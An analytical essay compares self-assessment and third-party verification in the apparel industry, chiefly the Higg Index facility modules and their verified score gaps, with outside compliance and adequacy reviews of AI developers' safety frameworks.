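# Self-assessment and third-party certification: what the Higg Index and apparel audits suggest for AI developers' safety frameworks

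## Self-assessment, verification and certification

An organisation can show that it meets a standard through self-assessment or third-party certification. In self-assessment, the organisation answers the standard's questions about itself and receives a score based on its answers. In third-party certification, an independent body inspects the organisation and grants or refuses a certificate. Clothing companies rely on both because a brand seldom owns the factories that sew, dye and wash its products, and its head office cannot see how much water a dye house abroad uses or whether the fire doors open. The companies that build the most capable AI systems raise a similar problem. They write their own rules for handling dangerous capabilities and largely judge for themselves whether they have followed them, while governments, customers and the public see little of what goes on inside. Apparel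 has the longer record, and researchers have measured parts of it.

### Who does the checking

The usual vocabulary comes from the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), which classifies checks by the checker's relation to the thing being examined. In a first-party check, an organisation checks itself, as when a factory manager records the water meter reading. In a second-party check, the checker has a user's interest in the result and is typically a customer, such as a clothing brand that sends its own staff to inspect a supplier. In a third-party check, the checker is a person or body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

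A check by a hired outsider is not necessarily third-party. ISO/IEC count an audit as first-party if a factory engages a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control, and as second-party if a brand engages an audit firm on the same terms to inspect its suppliers. Many social audits, which inspect a factory's labour and safety conditions, are borderline cases because the factory or its buyers usually commission them. ISO/IEC also list consumer-protection regulators as examples of second parties because they represent users.

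ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another organisation. Payment is not part of the definition, so an inspection firm can qualify as a third party to a factory that chose it, pays it and will decide whether to hire it again next year. ISO/IEC define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome, and whether such a firm is impartial is an empirical question.

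The checker's task matters as much as the checker's identity. Verifying means confirming with objective evidence that a claim about something that has already happened is true. Certifying means issuing a third-party statement that something meets specified requirements. (When an organisation issues such a statement about itself, the technical term is a declaration.) Suppose a dye house reports that it treats none of its wastewater, and earns few points for that answer. A verifier who visits and finds no treatment plant will confirm the answer, and the dye house will have an accurate but low score. A certifier whose standard required wastewater treatment would refuse the certificate.

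Unlike verification, certification has a pass mark. This loses some detail, because a buyer who sees only a certificate cannot tell whether the factory passed easily or barely. However, a certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate when the holder no longer meets the requirements. ISO/IEC's definitions include both, as well as surveillance, which means repeating the checks to keep a certificate valid. They also include accreditation, in which another body attests that the certifier is competent and impartial.

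Certificates are common in the garment trade, but they cover different things. Shenglu Fashion's *New OECD Study* (2025) summarises research based on an OECD survey of 32 brands and retailers and 37 suppliers in 2023. Some certificates cover a company's procedures for finding risks in its supply chain. Others, such as Global Organic Textile Standard certificates, cover labour or environmental conditions, and others trace cotton or wool to its origin. More than 80 percent of the brands and retailers required certificates from their suppliers. The suppliers typically paid for them, and their most common motive, named by 84 percent, was access to markets. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough. The OECD advised brands that a certificate is no "safe harbor" and that they still need to assess suppliers directly, talk to workers and provide channels for complaints.

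### The Higg Index

The best-known self-assessment in the industry is the Higg Index, a set of tools for measuring the environmental and social performance of companies, factories and materials. Walmart and the outdoor clothing company Patagonia founded the organisation behind it, the Sustainable Apparel Coalition, in 2009. The coalition adapted two earlier tools, one from Nike and one from a group of outdoor brands, and released the first version of the index in 2012. It renamed itself Cascale in 2024. Factories that supply several brands often answer the same questions many times, and part of the index's appeal was that one shared questionnaire would spare them this repetition.

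Cascale owns and governs the index. Its roughly 300 members include many of the brands, retailers and manufacturers whose performance the tools measure, so Cascale is not independent of the companies that answer its questions. A separate software company, Worldly, runs the only platform on which companies can use the tools. In November 2026 UL Solutions, a safety-testing and certification company, agreed to buy Worldly, and Worldly expects the sale to close in the first quarter of 2027. Cascale (2026) says it keeps control of the index.

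Of the five parts listed in Cascale's *Integrated Tools*, the Facility Environmental Module (Higg FEM) is the most relevant to accuracy and improvement. Factories complete this questionnaire every year about their energy, water, wastewater, waste, air emissions and chemicals. Gokaldas Exports, an Indian garment manufacturer, reported an average FEM score of 91 percent across its factories for 2025, up from 89 percent the year before.

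A factory can then have its answers verified. According to Cascale's *FEM Verification Program*, the factory requests a quote from a firm on an approved list. The verifier may be a second or a third party. Some verifiers visit the site and others work from emails, photographs and video calls, but a factory that wants to publicise its score must have a site visit. Cascale trains and examines the verifiers and runs a quality-assurance programme. The programme evaluates whether the process gives consistent and accurate results overall, and does not focus on the accuracy of any particular factory's assessment. In the 2026 edition of the module, Cascale keeps verification focused on Level 1, the most basic of three levels of questions.

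Factories also complete the Facility Social & Labor Module (FSLM), which covers hiring, wages, working hours, health and safety, and the treatment of workers. The Social & Labor Convergence Program (SLCP), which grew out of the same coalition, says that it supplies the questions and the rules for verifying the answers, and that Cascale adds the scoring. Cascale's *An Introduction to Higg FSLM* states that verification confirms that the factory "understood and answered" its questions correctly. A factory that truthfully reports illegal overtime can therefore hold a verified assessment, so buyers are wrong to take "verified" to mean that a factory has no violations.

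Brands and retailers have a separate questionnaire, the Brand & Retail Module, which covers environmental, social and governance matters across their business. Outside verification is also available for this module, and starts once the brand has submitted its complete self-assessment. Cascale's *Higg Brand & Retail Tool* compares this verification to the assurance that companies buy for their sustainability reports.

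The Higg Materials Sustainability Index (MSI) is a database that scores materials such as polyester, cashmere or leather from life-cycle data, which are estimates of the environmental impact of making them. It does not use questionnaires about companies' own conduct. Errors in the MSI therefore come from its data or method, and correcting them requires improving these rather than inspecting clothing brands. In the November 2026 update, Cascale added more than 20 materials using data from 10 contributors, and it plans to move the whole index to a new background database in 2027. The fifth tool, the Product Module, estimates the impacts of products.

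Little in the Higg Index is a brand's unverified opinion of itself, apart from Brand & Retail Module scores that nobody has checked, though people often read all Higg scores that way. FEM scores come from factories, and outsiders have verified many of them. Komar, an American clothing company, told Cascale that more than 275 of its suppliers had completed the FEM and that over 80 percent had gone through verification.

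Self-assessed figures can also be mistaken for verified ones. Dunelm, a British home-furnishings retailer, reported that 84 percent of its direct suppliers had completed the module, but that figure counts self-assessments whether or not anyone checked them. The chairman of Worldly has spoken of more than 40,000 facilities reporting "verified data", but suppliers can also share unverified self-assessments on the same platform. To judge whether a Higg score is right, a reader first needs to know which module it comes from and whether a verifier has checked it.

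### Safety frameworks at AI companies

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The typical concerns are catastrophic risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or the loss of human control over an AI system. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) counts 12 companies that had published a framework by May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It points out that outsiders, and even many employees and directors, often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework.

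A compliance review is an outside check of whether the developer did what its framework says. An adequacy review is an outside check of whether the framework, as the developer applies it, is enough to contain the risk. For example, a developer might promise to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a pathogen, and do so on schedule, but with a test too easy to reveal anything. A compliance reviewer might find nothing wrong with this, but an adequacy reviewer should object.

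Compliance review is the closer analogue to Higg verification, since both check an organisation's conduct against a text without judging the text itself. The comparison breaks down because an industry body writes the questions that every factory answers, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework and then applies it. A developer could therefore improve its compliance record by promising less, which a factory filling in the FEM cannot do.

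### Accuracy, prediction and causation

A scheme of scores or certificates can succeed in any of three ways without succeeding in the others. Its scores are accurate if they match what a competent outsider would find on the same day. They are predictive if factories that score high today tend to improve later, so that a buyer could use the scores to guess which factories will be cleaner in two years. The scheme causes improvement if factories end up cleaner than they would have been without it. Cascale's November 2026 statement that long-term engagement with the FEM "leads to real-world results" is a causal claim, and evidence that FEM answers are truthful cannot establish it.

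A hypothetical example shows how far apart these can be. Ten factories each burn 100 tonnes of coal a year. Four of them have already ordered efficient new boilers when a voluntary scoring scheme opens. Those four join, along with two factories that have no such plans, and the remaining four stay out. The questionnaire gives generous credit for energy investments under way, so the four with boilers on order score 80 and the other two participants score 40.

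| Factories | Score | Coal at the start (tonnes each) | Coal two years later | Coal two years later had the scheme never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 members with boilers on order | 80 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 members without | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 non-members without | none | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An inspector visits the six members and finds every answer true, so the scores are accurate. They also predict coal savings well, since the factories with 80 points each cut their coal use by 30 tonnes and the factories with 40 points cut nothing. The scheme's owner can also report that members now burn 80 tonnes on average, against 100 for non-members. But the last two columns are identical, because the factories would have installed the boilers anyway, so the scheme saved no coal.

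The 20-tonne gap between members and non-members is a selection effect, meaning that it arises because better performers join or stay in the scheme, not because the scheme improves them. Which members stay matters as much as which factories join. If the two low scorers quit after the second year, the members' average score rises from about 67 to 80 and their average coal use falls from 80 tonnes to 70, even though no factory has changed how it operates. A chart of the members' average scores would show a rise that could be mistaken for progress.

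In practice, nobody can observe the last column, and most of the difficulty in judging these schemes comes from having to estimate it. The most reliable method is to choose by lottery which factories enter the scheme, so that both groups contain roughly the same share of factories with boilers on order. Without a lottery, researchers compare members with non-members that looked similar beforehand. This is weaker because the difference between them, here a boiler order, may not appear in anyone's data.

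A scheme that only predicts is still useful to some people. In the example, a brand that wants to buy from factories with falling coal use would do well to follow the scores, but a government that wanted less coal burned would have wasted its effort. Inaccurate scores can also accompany real improvement. A manager filling in the form might notice a leaking steam pipe, for instance, while overrating the factory on everything else.

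Selection bias affects certification as much as self-assessment, and perhaps more. OECD research summarised by Shenglu Fashion found that small and informal suppliers struggle with the cost and entry requirements of certification. Certified factories are therefore likely to differ from the rest even before they are certified, and anyone who simply compares the two groups will attribute to certification advantages that came from size and money.

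The same caution applies to AI developers. Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because employees in earlier research performed better when they anticipated an audit. By May 2025, two developers, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews. If these two keep their promises better than their rivals, the reviews may be the reason, or the companies may have volunteered because they already expected to pass.

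## What changes when an outsider checks a Higg factory score

Accuracy is easier to measure for the Higg FEM than for most self-assessments because many factories get two scores for the same year. The first comes from the factory's own answers, and the second from those answers after a verifier has corrected them. The difference roughly measures how much factories overrate themselves, but it also depends on how the scoring works and how much the verifier checked.

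### How answers become a score

The FEM has seven sections: environmental management, energy and greenhouse gases, water, wastewater, air emissions, waste, and chemicals. Under Cascale's *Higg FEM4.0 Scoring Methodology*, each section is scored out of 100 and counts for a seventh of the total score, which is also out of 100. If a factory has no air emissions, the other six sections share that section's weight equally. A factory scores zero overall if it has no valid operating licence, or if it lacks a required environmental permit without a valid reason.

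Each section has three levels of questions. Level 1 is worth 25 points and covers basic management, such as knowing where the factory's water comes from. Level 2 is worth 50 points and covers baselines, targets and the tracking of improvements. Level 3 is worth 25 points and covers leading practices. The scored questions within a level generally share its points equally. A "yes" usually earns full points, a "partial yes" half and a "no" nothing, with many exceptions. Some factories answer fewer levels. For example, a factory in an area of low water risk that uses little water, and none in production, answers only the Level 1 water questions, which are then worth all 100 points.

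A factory can earn points at Levels 2 and 3 of a section only if it has answered every scored Level 1 question there positively. One wrong answer at Level 1 can therefore lower the score by far more than that question is worth. Suppose a water section has five scored Level 1 questions worth five points each. A factory answers "yes" to all five and earns another 30 points at Level 2 and 5 at Level 3, so its section score is 60. A verifier then finds that one of the five answers should have been "no". The factory loses the five points for that question and all 35 points from the higher levels. Its section score falls to 20, and its total score falls by almost six points. If the wrong answer had been to a five-point question at Level 2, the total would have fallen by less than one point.

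### The verifier's visit

Verification is optional. Factories that choose it follow the procedure in Cascale's *Higg Facility Environmental Module (FEM) Verification Protocol* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. Before the verification starts, the verifier reads the self-assessment and the uploaded records. The verifier also sends the factory a plan at least ten working days ahead, so the factory knows when the verifier is coming.

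The verifier starts the visit by meeting managers and reminding them that this is not an audit and that there is no minimum score. The verifier then inspects the site, including boiler rooms, chemical stores, the wastewater outlet and any locked rooms, and talks to the environmental manager. Cascale also recommends talking to workers from different departments and shifts. The verifier may take photographs only with the factory's permission.

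The verifier compares utility bills and meter logs with the factory's reported totals, and looks into unexplained changes of more than about 10 percent from the previous year. The verifier marks each answer as accurate or inaccurate, corrects the inaccurate ones, and gives a written reason for each correction. In Cascale's example, a factory answers "yes" to tracking water from all its sources. The verifier finds that it does not track groundwater for domestic use, and changes the answer to "partial yes".

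Verification takes one verifier one to three working days, or longer if the factory and the verification firm agree. Cascale recommends two days for most factories and requires two days on site for some, such as fabric mills that use water in production. That may be enough time to go through a year of bills, but the verifier sees the factory operating only on days its managers knew about in advance.

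In a remote check, the factory supplies photographs or short videos, which are usually no more than two weeks old. Cascale forbids staged photographs, but factory staff still choose what to record.

A colleague of the verifier who took no part in the verification reviews the result before the factory sees it. The factory can then accept the result, ask for changes or dispute it. If the factory and the verifier agree on a change, the verifier makes it. Customers see the result only after the factory has accepted and posted it, so the factory can dispute the findings before any buyer sees them. After posting the result, the factory can download what Worldly's *FEM Verification Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* calls a certificate, although the verifier cannot refuse one for poor performance.

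### Who pays and who supervises

The factory picks the verification firm, and either the factory or a brand pays the firm a negotiated fee. Each verification also has an access fee, which Cascale's *Member FAQs* (2024) put at $350 from January 2026, up from $300. The firm collects this from non-members and passes it to Cascale, which spends it on developing the index and its verification programme. Cascale members get 10 or 25 verifications without the access fee, depending on when they joined. Cascale therefore has some financial interest in the number of verifications, though not in their results.

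Cascale's *Higg Facility Environmental Module (FEM) Verification Program* (2026) contains several protections against conflicts of interest. Firms may not use freelance verifiers. A verifier who has advised or trained a factory may not verify it for two years. Under the protocol, the same person should not verify a factory two years running, although a firm can register an exception without approval.

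These rules mostly concern personal ties. A firm can keep the same factory as a client by sending a different employee, and Worldly does not consider it a conflict of interest for one firm to both train and verify a factory, as long as different people do each job. The firm still has an incentive to get hired again. Economists have tested the effect of this incentive on pollution auditors.

Sumerra, which manages the programme for Cascale, supervises the verification firms. It scores verifiers, reviews some reports without a site visit, has some factories verified again, and can invalidate a verified assessment. Cascale's *Strengthening Data Quality in the Higg FEM* (Lardeau, 2025) reports that these checks increased and that new automated rules cut the number of verified assessments with clear errors by more than half. It does not give the starting number, so a reader cannot tell how many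 such errors remain. Software also flagged more than 12,000 possible outliers in factories' answers about 2024, and factories corrected 41 percent of them. The rest could be unusual but true figures, or mistakes that nobody fixed at that stage.

Verifiers of the social module make errors too. SLCP sorts mistakes in verified reports into 20 categories and finds the same ones in many reports. These are the verifiers' own mistakes, so they do not show how often verifiers change a factory's answers.

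### How far scores fall

The largest reported gap is from the Bangladeshi apparel industry, where self-assessed scores were 19.06 points higher than an external assessor's. Chong (2022) describes this as "approximately 33% of the total score" in *An investigation of Higg Index evaluation towards the sustainable development*, a master's research report at Universiti Malaya. The comparison used FEM 3.0, the previous version of the module.

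The 33 percent figure could mean two things. If the 19.06-point drop is 33 percent of the self-assessed score, the average fell from about 58 to about 39. If it is 33 percent of the external assessor's score, the average fell from about 77 to about 58. In the first case, a buyer who trusted the self-assessment would have believed that a factory with average scores earned more than half the available points, when it earned well under half.

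There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. The university restricts access to the full text, and the public abstract doesn't state how many factories Chong studied or how Chong selected them. It also omits the spread of the differences, so a few very inaccurate self-assessments could account for much of the average. Chong reports the gap to five decimal places, but that precision is not evidence that the gap would be similar at other factories.

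A pilot by the Sustainable Apparel Coalition, as Cascale was then called, produced better-described data. The coalition's *FEM 2.0 Verification Updates* (2016) covers 206 verifications in 15 countries between July 2015 and January 2016. It gives average scores for three types of factory and for factories that outside bodies have certified to ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems.

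| Group | Self-assessed | Verified | Drop in points | Drop as share of self-assessed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting, sewing and assembly | 45 | 41 | 4 | 9% |
| Chemical supply, dyeing and printing | 60 | 52 | 8 | 13% |
| Spinning, weaving and knitting | 57 | 46 | 11 | 19% |
| ISO 14001 | 67 | 56 | 11 | 16% |

All four averages fell, but by much less than in Chong's data. The two sources used different versions of the module, so the difference between them does not show that overrating became worse over time. The pilot slightly supports the first reading of Chong's percentage, since a self-assessed average of 58 is within the pilot's range and 77 is well above it.

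The FEM 3.0 scoring rules may also explain part of the difference between the two results. According to Worldly's *How are scores in the EMS section affected?*, FEM 3.0 gave the three levels the same weights as the current version does. If corrections at Level 1 also blocked points at the higher levels, a few corrections could have produced a drop as large as Chong's.

Overrating also distorted comparisons in the pilot. Spinners and weavers scored 12 points higher than sewing factories in the self-assessment, but only 5 points higher after verification. The order of the three factory types did not change, so the self-assessed scores still had some use for comparing them. The factories with ISO 14001 had the highest scores before and after verification, yet they overrated themselves by as many points as the spinners and weavers did.

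A score can drop even if the factory answered honestly, because verifiers need evidence. A factory that does something useful but keeps no records can lose points for it. Most scored questions reward a "yes", so missing records tend to push scores down. A verifier may also miss problems or go easy on a client, in which case the verified score is also too high. The figures cover only verified factories. Many of these probably expected a check when they filled in the form, and factories that expect none may be less careful.

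### Why Cascale narrowed the check

When Chong wrote, verifiers checked much more than they do now. Under the Sustainable Apparel Coalition's *Higg Facility Environmental Module (FEM) Verification Protocol* (2022), they checked every question that applied to the factory. In 2024 they checked only a core set of questions, and since 2025 they have checked all Level 1 questions but none from higher levels.

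Cascale's *Higg FEM Verification* attributes the change largely to growth. Verifications rose by an average of 60 percent a year after the programme began in 2018, but the number of verifiers rose by only 70 percent between 2019 and 2022, from 230 to 390. At the average growth rate, verifications would have roughly quadrupled over those three years, leaving each verifier with more than twice as many to do. Cascale acknowledges that quality was "a trade off during this growth phase". It also blames a shortage of skills, too little time, and a method, borrowed from audits, that did not suit all the uses of the FEM. It expected the longer questionnaire in FEM 4.0 to make these problems worse.

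Cost was the other main reason. Factories were already paying for several environmental programmes, and Cascale wanted to keep the price of verification at its FEM 3.0 level. The core set for 2024 therefore covered legal requirements, basic management practices, and the figures needed to calculate greenhouse gas emissions and water use. Cascale recommended two days for verification and set a limit of three. A factory could not have the whole questionnaire verified, even if it was willing to pay.

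There is a reasonable case for concentrating checks on the basics. In the 2021 assessments, more than half of factories failed to complete Level 1 in every one of the seven sections. If a factory has failed Level 1, checking its higher-level answers would not change its score. Cascale also reports that most brands using the FEM with many suppliers mainly needed reliable information on basic practices and certain quantities.

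The case is much weaker for factories with high scores, which have the most reason to advertise them. Under the standard weights, a factory with 80 points gets at least 55 of them from Levels 2 and 3, where no verifier has checked its answers. These unchecked answers and the corrected Level 1 answers together produce what Cascale calls a "Partially Verified Score". If a factory has met Level 1 in full and claims another 60 points, a verifier can confirm every Level 1 answer and the factory will score 85, even if it deserves only half of the other 60.

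Cascale now tells factories that they can share "verified Higg FEM Level 1 results", which is a more accurate description than "verified score". Some users are still unsure how self-assessed scores differ from verified ones. This was a common subject in the more than 400 questions to Cascale's guidance site that Green (2026) reviewed in *What Users are Really Asking About the Higg Index*.

The narrower scope particularly affects claims of improvement. In the 2022 protocol's worked example, a factory said it had reduced the water it took from one source. The verifier changed the answer to "no" because the factory had not adjusted for changes in production. Cascale has since replaced this example with the one about tracking groundwater. Verifiers still check yearly totals for energy, water and production, so a brand with two years of verified data could calculate a reduction itself. However,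 it can no longer assume that a verifier has examined the factory's own account of its progress.

Cascale did intend to bring the higher levels back. Its director of verification, Mane (2024), argued in *Level 1 Verification Is Great, What About Full Higg FEM Verification?* that they needed a method closer to coaching. One Level 2 question asks whether the factory has a plan to phase out coal. Mane wanted the verifier to help the factory overcome obstacles to giving up coal, not merely mark its answer accurate or inaccurate. This might do more for the environment than a conventional check, but it fits poorly with Cascale's rule that a verifier who has advised a factory must wait two years before verifying it. A verifier could also check whether a plan exists without coaching the factory.

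In September 2025, Cascale published a paper on verifying Levels 2 and 3. In April 2026, it announced that it had paused expanding verification to these levels to protect the "quality and practicality" of the programme (Cascale, 2026). It is instead testing quarterly remote checks of energy, water and production figures, which could catch errors earlier but would not cover the higher levels.

The announcement accompanied Cascale's annual report on verification in 2025, when verifiers completed 13,500 verifications in more than 70 countries. Lardeau counted 570 trained verifiers in November 2025, or about 24 verifications each. At the recommended two days per factory, that is about 47 days of checking per verifier. Preparation and writing take additional time, and some countries have few verifiers, but these figures do not suggest an overall shortage of people for the current, narrower check.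 Adding Levels 2 and 3 would require more time at each factory and more chemical specialists, and someone would have to pay for both.

Cascale credits verification with improving accuracy in its announcement, but gives no average difference between self-assessed and verified scores. Even if Cascale published one, it would not be comparable with Chong's 19-point difference, because verifiers now do not check most of the answers behind a high score. The difference could therefore shrink without factories assessing themselves more accurately.

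## Whether factories that report Higg scores improve

Brands hoped that factories would use less energy and pollute less if they measured themselves every year with the FEM. The main independent study of this question found that the FEM had limited effects on its own. Cascale has since published more encouraging figures, but they do not separate factories that improved from weak factories that stopped reporting.

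### The Berkeley study

Dara O'Rourke, a professor of environmental and labour policy at the University of California, Berkeley, and Niklas Lollo, then a doctoral student there, studied the module between 2015 and 2018. The Sustainable Apparel Coalition gave them full access to its data. Their paper, *Measurement without Clear Incentives to Improve*, published in August 2020, draws on three years of FEM data, a survey of top-performing factories, and case studies of eight factories in Bangladesh and China, according to the trade publication Just Style.

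In *Interview with Dara O'Rourke*, O'Rourke told Subir Ghosh that the data covered thousands of factories, which had each answered hundreds of questions. Managers in Bangladesh were open to visits, but those at many Chinese factories refused them. The factories that let the researchers in may therefore have been better run than the ones that did not.

According to Ecotextile News, O'Rourke and Lollo concluded that the FEM had "foundational" effects but not "transformative" ones. The industry had gained a common way to measure factories, but measurement alone had done little to change how they operated. O'Rourke had expected managers to fill in the questionnaire, see what they could improve, and decide whether to do it. Some did, but he told Ghosh he was surprised by how much a factory's connections to brands mattered. Factories also needed a brand to train their staff, reward improvements,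 or introduce them to people who could help. This took far more work than the researchers had expected.

The study cannot show how much the FEM itself contributed. Every factory in the coalition's data had used the module, so there was no comparison group. The survey has a similar weakness because it covered only top performers. If eight in ten top performers and eight in ten poor performers had received help from a brand, that help would do little to explain the difference between them. Brands may also have preferred to help factories whose managers were already keen to improve. Verifiers had probably checked few of the answers, since the coalition's full verification programme began only in 2018.

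### Why measurement alone may not be enough

O'Rourke's explanation is largely financial. Environmental and social requirements add to a factory's costs, but buyers rarely pay more or offer longer contracts in return. Many also set payment terms of 90 or 120 days, or longer, which leaves the factory with less cash to invest.

Suppose a new boiler costs $200,000 and saves $40,000 of fuel a year. It would pay for itself in five years, but a manager whose largest customer has placed orders only for next season may not want to risk buying it. The FEM might help the manager notice that the old boiler wastes fuel, but a five-year contract would do more to get it replaced.

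O'Rourke and Lollo suggested that factories might have enough reason to improve if their scores affected how many orders they got. They thought this would probably work only if people outside the industry could see the scores. At the time, factories shared them privately with their buyers. A brand could therefore collect scores, keep buying from the cheapest supplier, and face no criticism. O'Rourke and Lollo also expected publishing the scores to help the best factories win orders.

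The head of labour rights at the Laudes Foundation, which funded the study, similarly argued that voluntary schemes hold companies to account only through public disclosure (*Environmental transformation blocked without transparency and incentives says study from UC Berkeley*).

Tying orders to scores, however, gives factories more reason to overrate themselves, and verifiers no longer check the answers that earn most of the points. To guard against this, a brand would need to pay for wider checks or tie orders to something easier to measure, such as energy use per garment.

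Some later evidence is consistent with the view that buyers' demands lead factories to improve. Gokaldas Exports, an Indian garment manufacturer, uses the FEM to find its weaker factories, and Cascale reports that the company cut water use in its laundries by 40 percent with new machinery. But the head of Gokaldas said that it invested in sustainability "because we understood that brands are requiring it".

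Stronger evidence on direct brand involvement comes from a programme unrelated to Higg scores. Nike encouraged its suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, which organises production to reduce waste and delays. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2015) compared changes at factories that adopted the system with changes over the same period at those that had not, using data from more than 300 factories in 11 countries. This method accounts for fixed differences between the two groups, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that adopters were already improving faster. Adoption was associated with a 15-percentage-point fall in violations of labour standards, mainly on wages and working hours. The study found no effect on health and safety, so even close involvement by a brand may fix some problems and leave others.

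### The coalition's reply

The coalition accepted most of the criticism. Cascale (2020), in a joint statement with the software company Higg Co (now Worldly), agreed that scores should be transparent and said factories would be able to share all verified assessments within months. Its director, Amina Razvi, called the lack of incentives an industry-wide problem. She described the FEM as a measurement tool that helps only if brands act on the results.

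This is a reasonable defence of the questionnaire, but making it means accepting the study's main point. If improvement depends on what brands do with the scores, the number of factories reporting scores is weak evidence of how many are improving.

Jason Kibbey, the head of Higg Co, objected that the study mostly concerned FEM 2.0 and that version 3.0 was considerably different. He also said that the gap between self-assessed and verified scores was shrinking and that more brands were using scores in their purchasing, but his statement included no figures for either claim. O'Rourke agreed that version 3.0 was better, partly because the coalition had acted on early findings from his research, but he and Lollo maintained that it had not solved the problems of transparency and incentives.

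The changes since then have gone further on transparency than on incentives. Factories can choose whether to publicise verified results, and those with poor results have little reason to. O'Rourke told Ghosh that the study's recommendation on incentives would probably be the hardest to carry out.

### More factories meet the baseline over time

Figures that Cascale published in November 2026 seem to show factories improving steadily. 24 percent of factories met its baseline requirements the first time they submitted the FEM, compared with 37 percent by their fifth yearly cycle.

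The baseline consists of basic management practices. Cascale's *Foundational Environmental Performance (FEP)* describes it as a subset of the existing Level 1 questions, which Cascale chose after consulting 80 people from more than 30 organisations. It covers legal compliance, the basics of an environmental management system, and areas such as energy, water, waste and chemicals. A factory that starts keeping proper water records could move closer to the baseline without using any less water.

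Cascale does not state whether the 24 and 37 percent figures cover the same factories at different times. If they do not, the whole increase could come from failing factories that stopped reporting. Suppose 100 factories submit the FEM for the first time and 24 meet the baseline. Over the next four years, 35 of the failing factories stop reporting, and nothing changes at the others. The same 24 factories are now 37 percent of the 65 that still report.

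This requires only about 10 percent of the factories to leave each year, but it also assumes that every factory that leaves is failing, which is extreme. The table shows how many factories must have improved under different assumptions about which 35 left, if none that stayed got worse.

| Which 35 factories left | Passing at the start, among the 65 that stayed | Passing in the fifth cycle | Factories that improved |
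|---|---|---|---|
| 35 failing | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 27 failing and 8 passing | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| 11 failing and 24 passing | 0 | 24 | 24 |

In the middle row, passing and failing factories are about equally likely to leave. The last row is as extreme as the first, but in the opposite direction. Cascale's two percentages are consistent with all three rows. Failing factories seem more likely to leave than passing ones, because a factory that is short of money may neglect its environmental management and then lose customers or close. If so, a group like this would fall somewhere between the first two rows, with some improvement but less than the percentages suggest.

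The two figures may also come from groups of factories that joined at different times. A factory that completed its fifth cycle in a row for 2025 started in 2021, under an older version of the questionnaire. Factories that joined early may have been larger or had more demanding customers than those that joined in 2025. If so, they could have a higher pass rate without having improved.

Cascale also does not state whether verifiers had checked the answers. Cascale's *Report Shows Verification Boosts Consumer Goods Environmental Performance Data Quality* (2026) counts 13,500 verifications in 2025, while the November announcement refers to more than 20,000 participating companies. Unless the figures cover only some participants, they probably include many unchecked answers. Experience could affect these answers in either direction. A manager filling in the form for the fifth time knows which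 answers earn points, but may also have learned from a verifier's corrections to answer more carefully.

Cascale also reports that 8,186 factories met every baseline practice in the 2025 assessment, but does not say how many submitted one. Without that total, the count cannot show whether the typical factory is improving. The pass rate would be 41 percent if 20,000 factories submitted assessments, above the rate for either first-time or fifth-cycle factories, but 20 percent if 40,000 did, below both.

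It also found that factories made progress on 14 of the 16 practices that had the most room for improvement in 2023. This is encouraging because the progress was not limited to one or two easy questions. However, the averages for many practices would also rise if factories with weak management stopped reporting.

Cascale could settle most of this with data that it and Worldly should already have. It could publish what share of the factories that reached their fifth cycle had passed in their first. If 24 percent had, the rise to 37 percent would be real improvement in their answers, while a share of 37 percent would mean no net improvement. Cascale could also publish the last results of the factories that left, and repeat the comparison using only answers that verifiers had checked in both years.

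### The 22 percent cut in emissions

Cascale's other main claim is that "engaged facilities" cut their Scope 1 and 2 greenhouse gas emissions by 22 percent in four years, or about 6 percent a year. Scope 1 covers the factory's own emissions, such as from burning coal in a boiler, and Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam or heat it buys. A cut of this size would matter more than a higher pass rate for management practices.

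As with the pass rates, it is unclear whether Cascale followed the same factories and whether verifiers had checked the factories' figures. Cascale also does not define "engaged". If the term means factories that kept reporting every year, the figure leaves out those that quit, which may have done worse.

It is also unclear whether the 22 percent refers to total emissions or to emissions per unit of output. Suppose a factory emits 1,000 tonnes while making a million shirts. If it loses orders and makes 780,000 shirts in the same way, its total emissions fall by 22 percent, but its emissions per shirt stay the same. If it instead cuts emissions per shirt by 22 percent and expands to 1.2 million shirts, its total falls by only about 6 percent. Total emissions would therefore show a larger improvement in the first case, even though the factory became cleaner only in the second.

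Some of the fall may have come from outside the factories. When a power company replaces coal with solar, its customers' Scope 2 emissions fall even if they do nothing. Cascale has also changed its calculations. Its *Higg FEM 2025 GHG and Energy Comparability Guidance* (2025) lists new emission factors (the amount of greenhouse gas assumed for each unit of energy) for purchased steam, district heating, petrol and several other sources. If the new method gives 0.9 tonnes where the old one gave 1 tonne, reported emissions fall by 10 percent with no change at the factory. Cascale expects the effect to be small for most uses, so it is unlikely to explain much of the 22 percent. Cascale recommends that companies disclose the effect when they compare years, but its own November announcement does not mention it.

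Even a real reduction may have little to do with the FEM. Cascale's case study of Coats, a British thread manufacturer, reports that the company cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by more than half between 2019 and 2025, and calls this "a direct outcome of using consistent data". But Coats learned from its own data platform that its efficiency gains were running out, and then turned to solar panels, renewable electricity and cleaner fuels. The FEM gave Coats a common format for measuring its sites and reporting to customers, but the company might well have made the same investments without it.

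Cascale's analysis of the whole industry, *New Report Finds Apparel Decarbonization Progress Off-Track* (2026), is much less positive. It uses verified FEM data for 2023 and 2024 and finds only marginal improvement in the carbon intensity of the energy factories use. Coal supplied 31 percent of their energy in both years and renewables 2 percent. Among factories that make materials such as fabric, coal's share was 40 percent.

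These results are compatible with the 22 percent figure. A factory that insulates its pipes burns less coal and emits less, even though its emissions per unit of energy stay the same. The two analyses also cover different periods and perhaps different factories. But the verified data make it unlikely that a broad move to cleaner energy produced the reduction, at least between 2023 and 2024. Lower energy use, lower production or a change in which factories reported more likely explains it.

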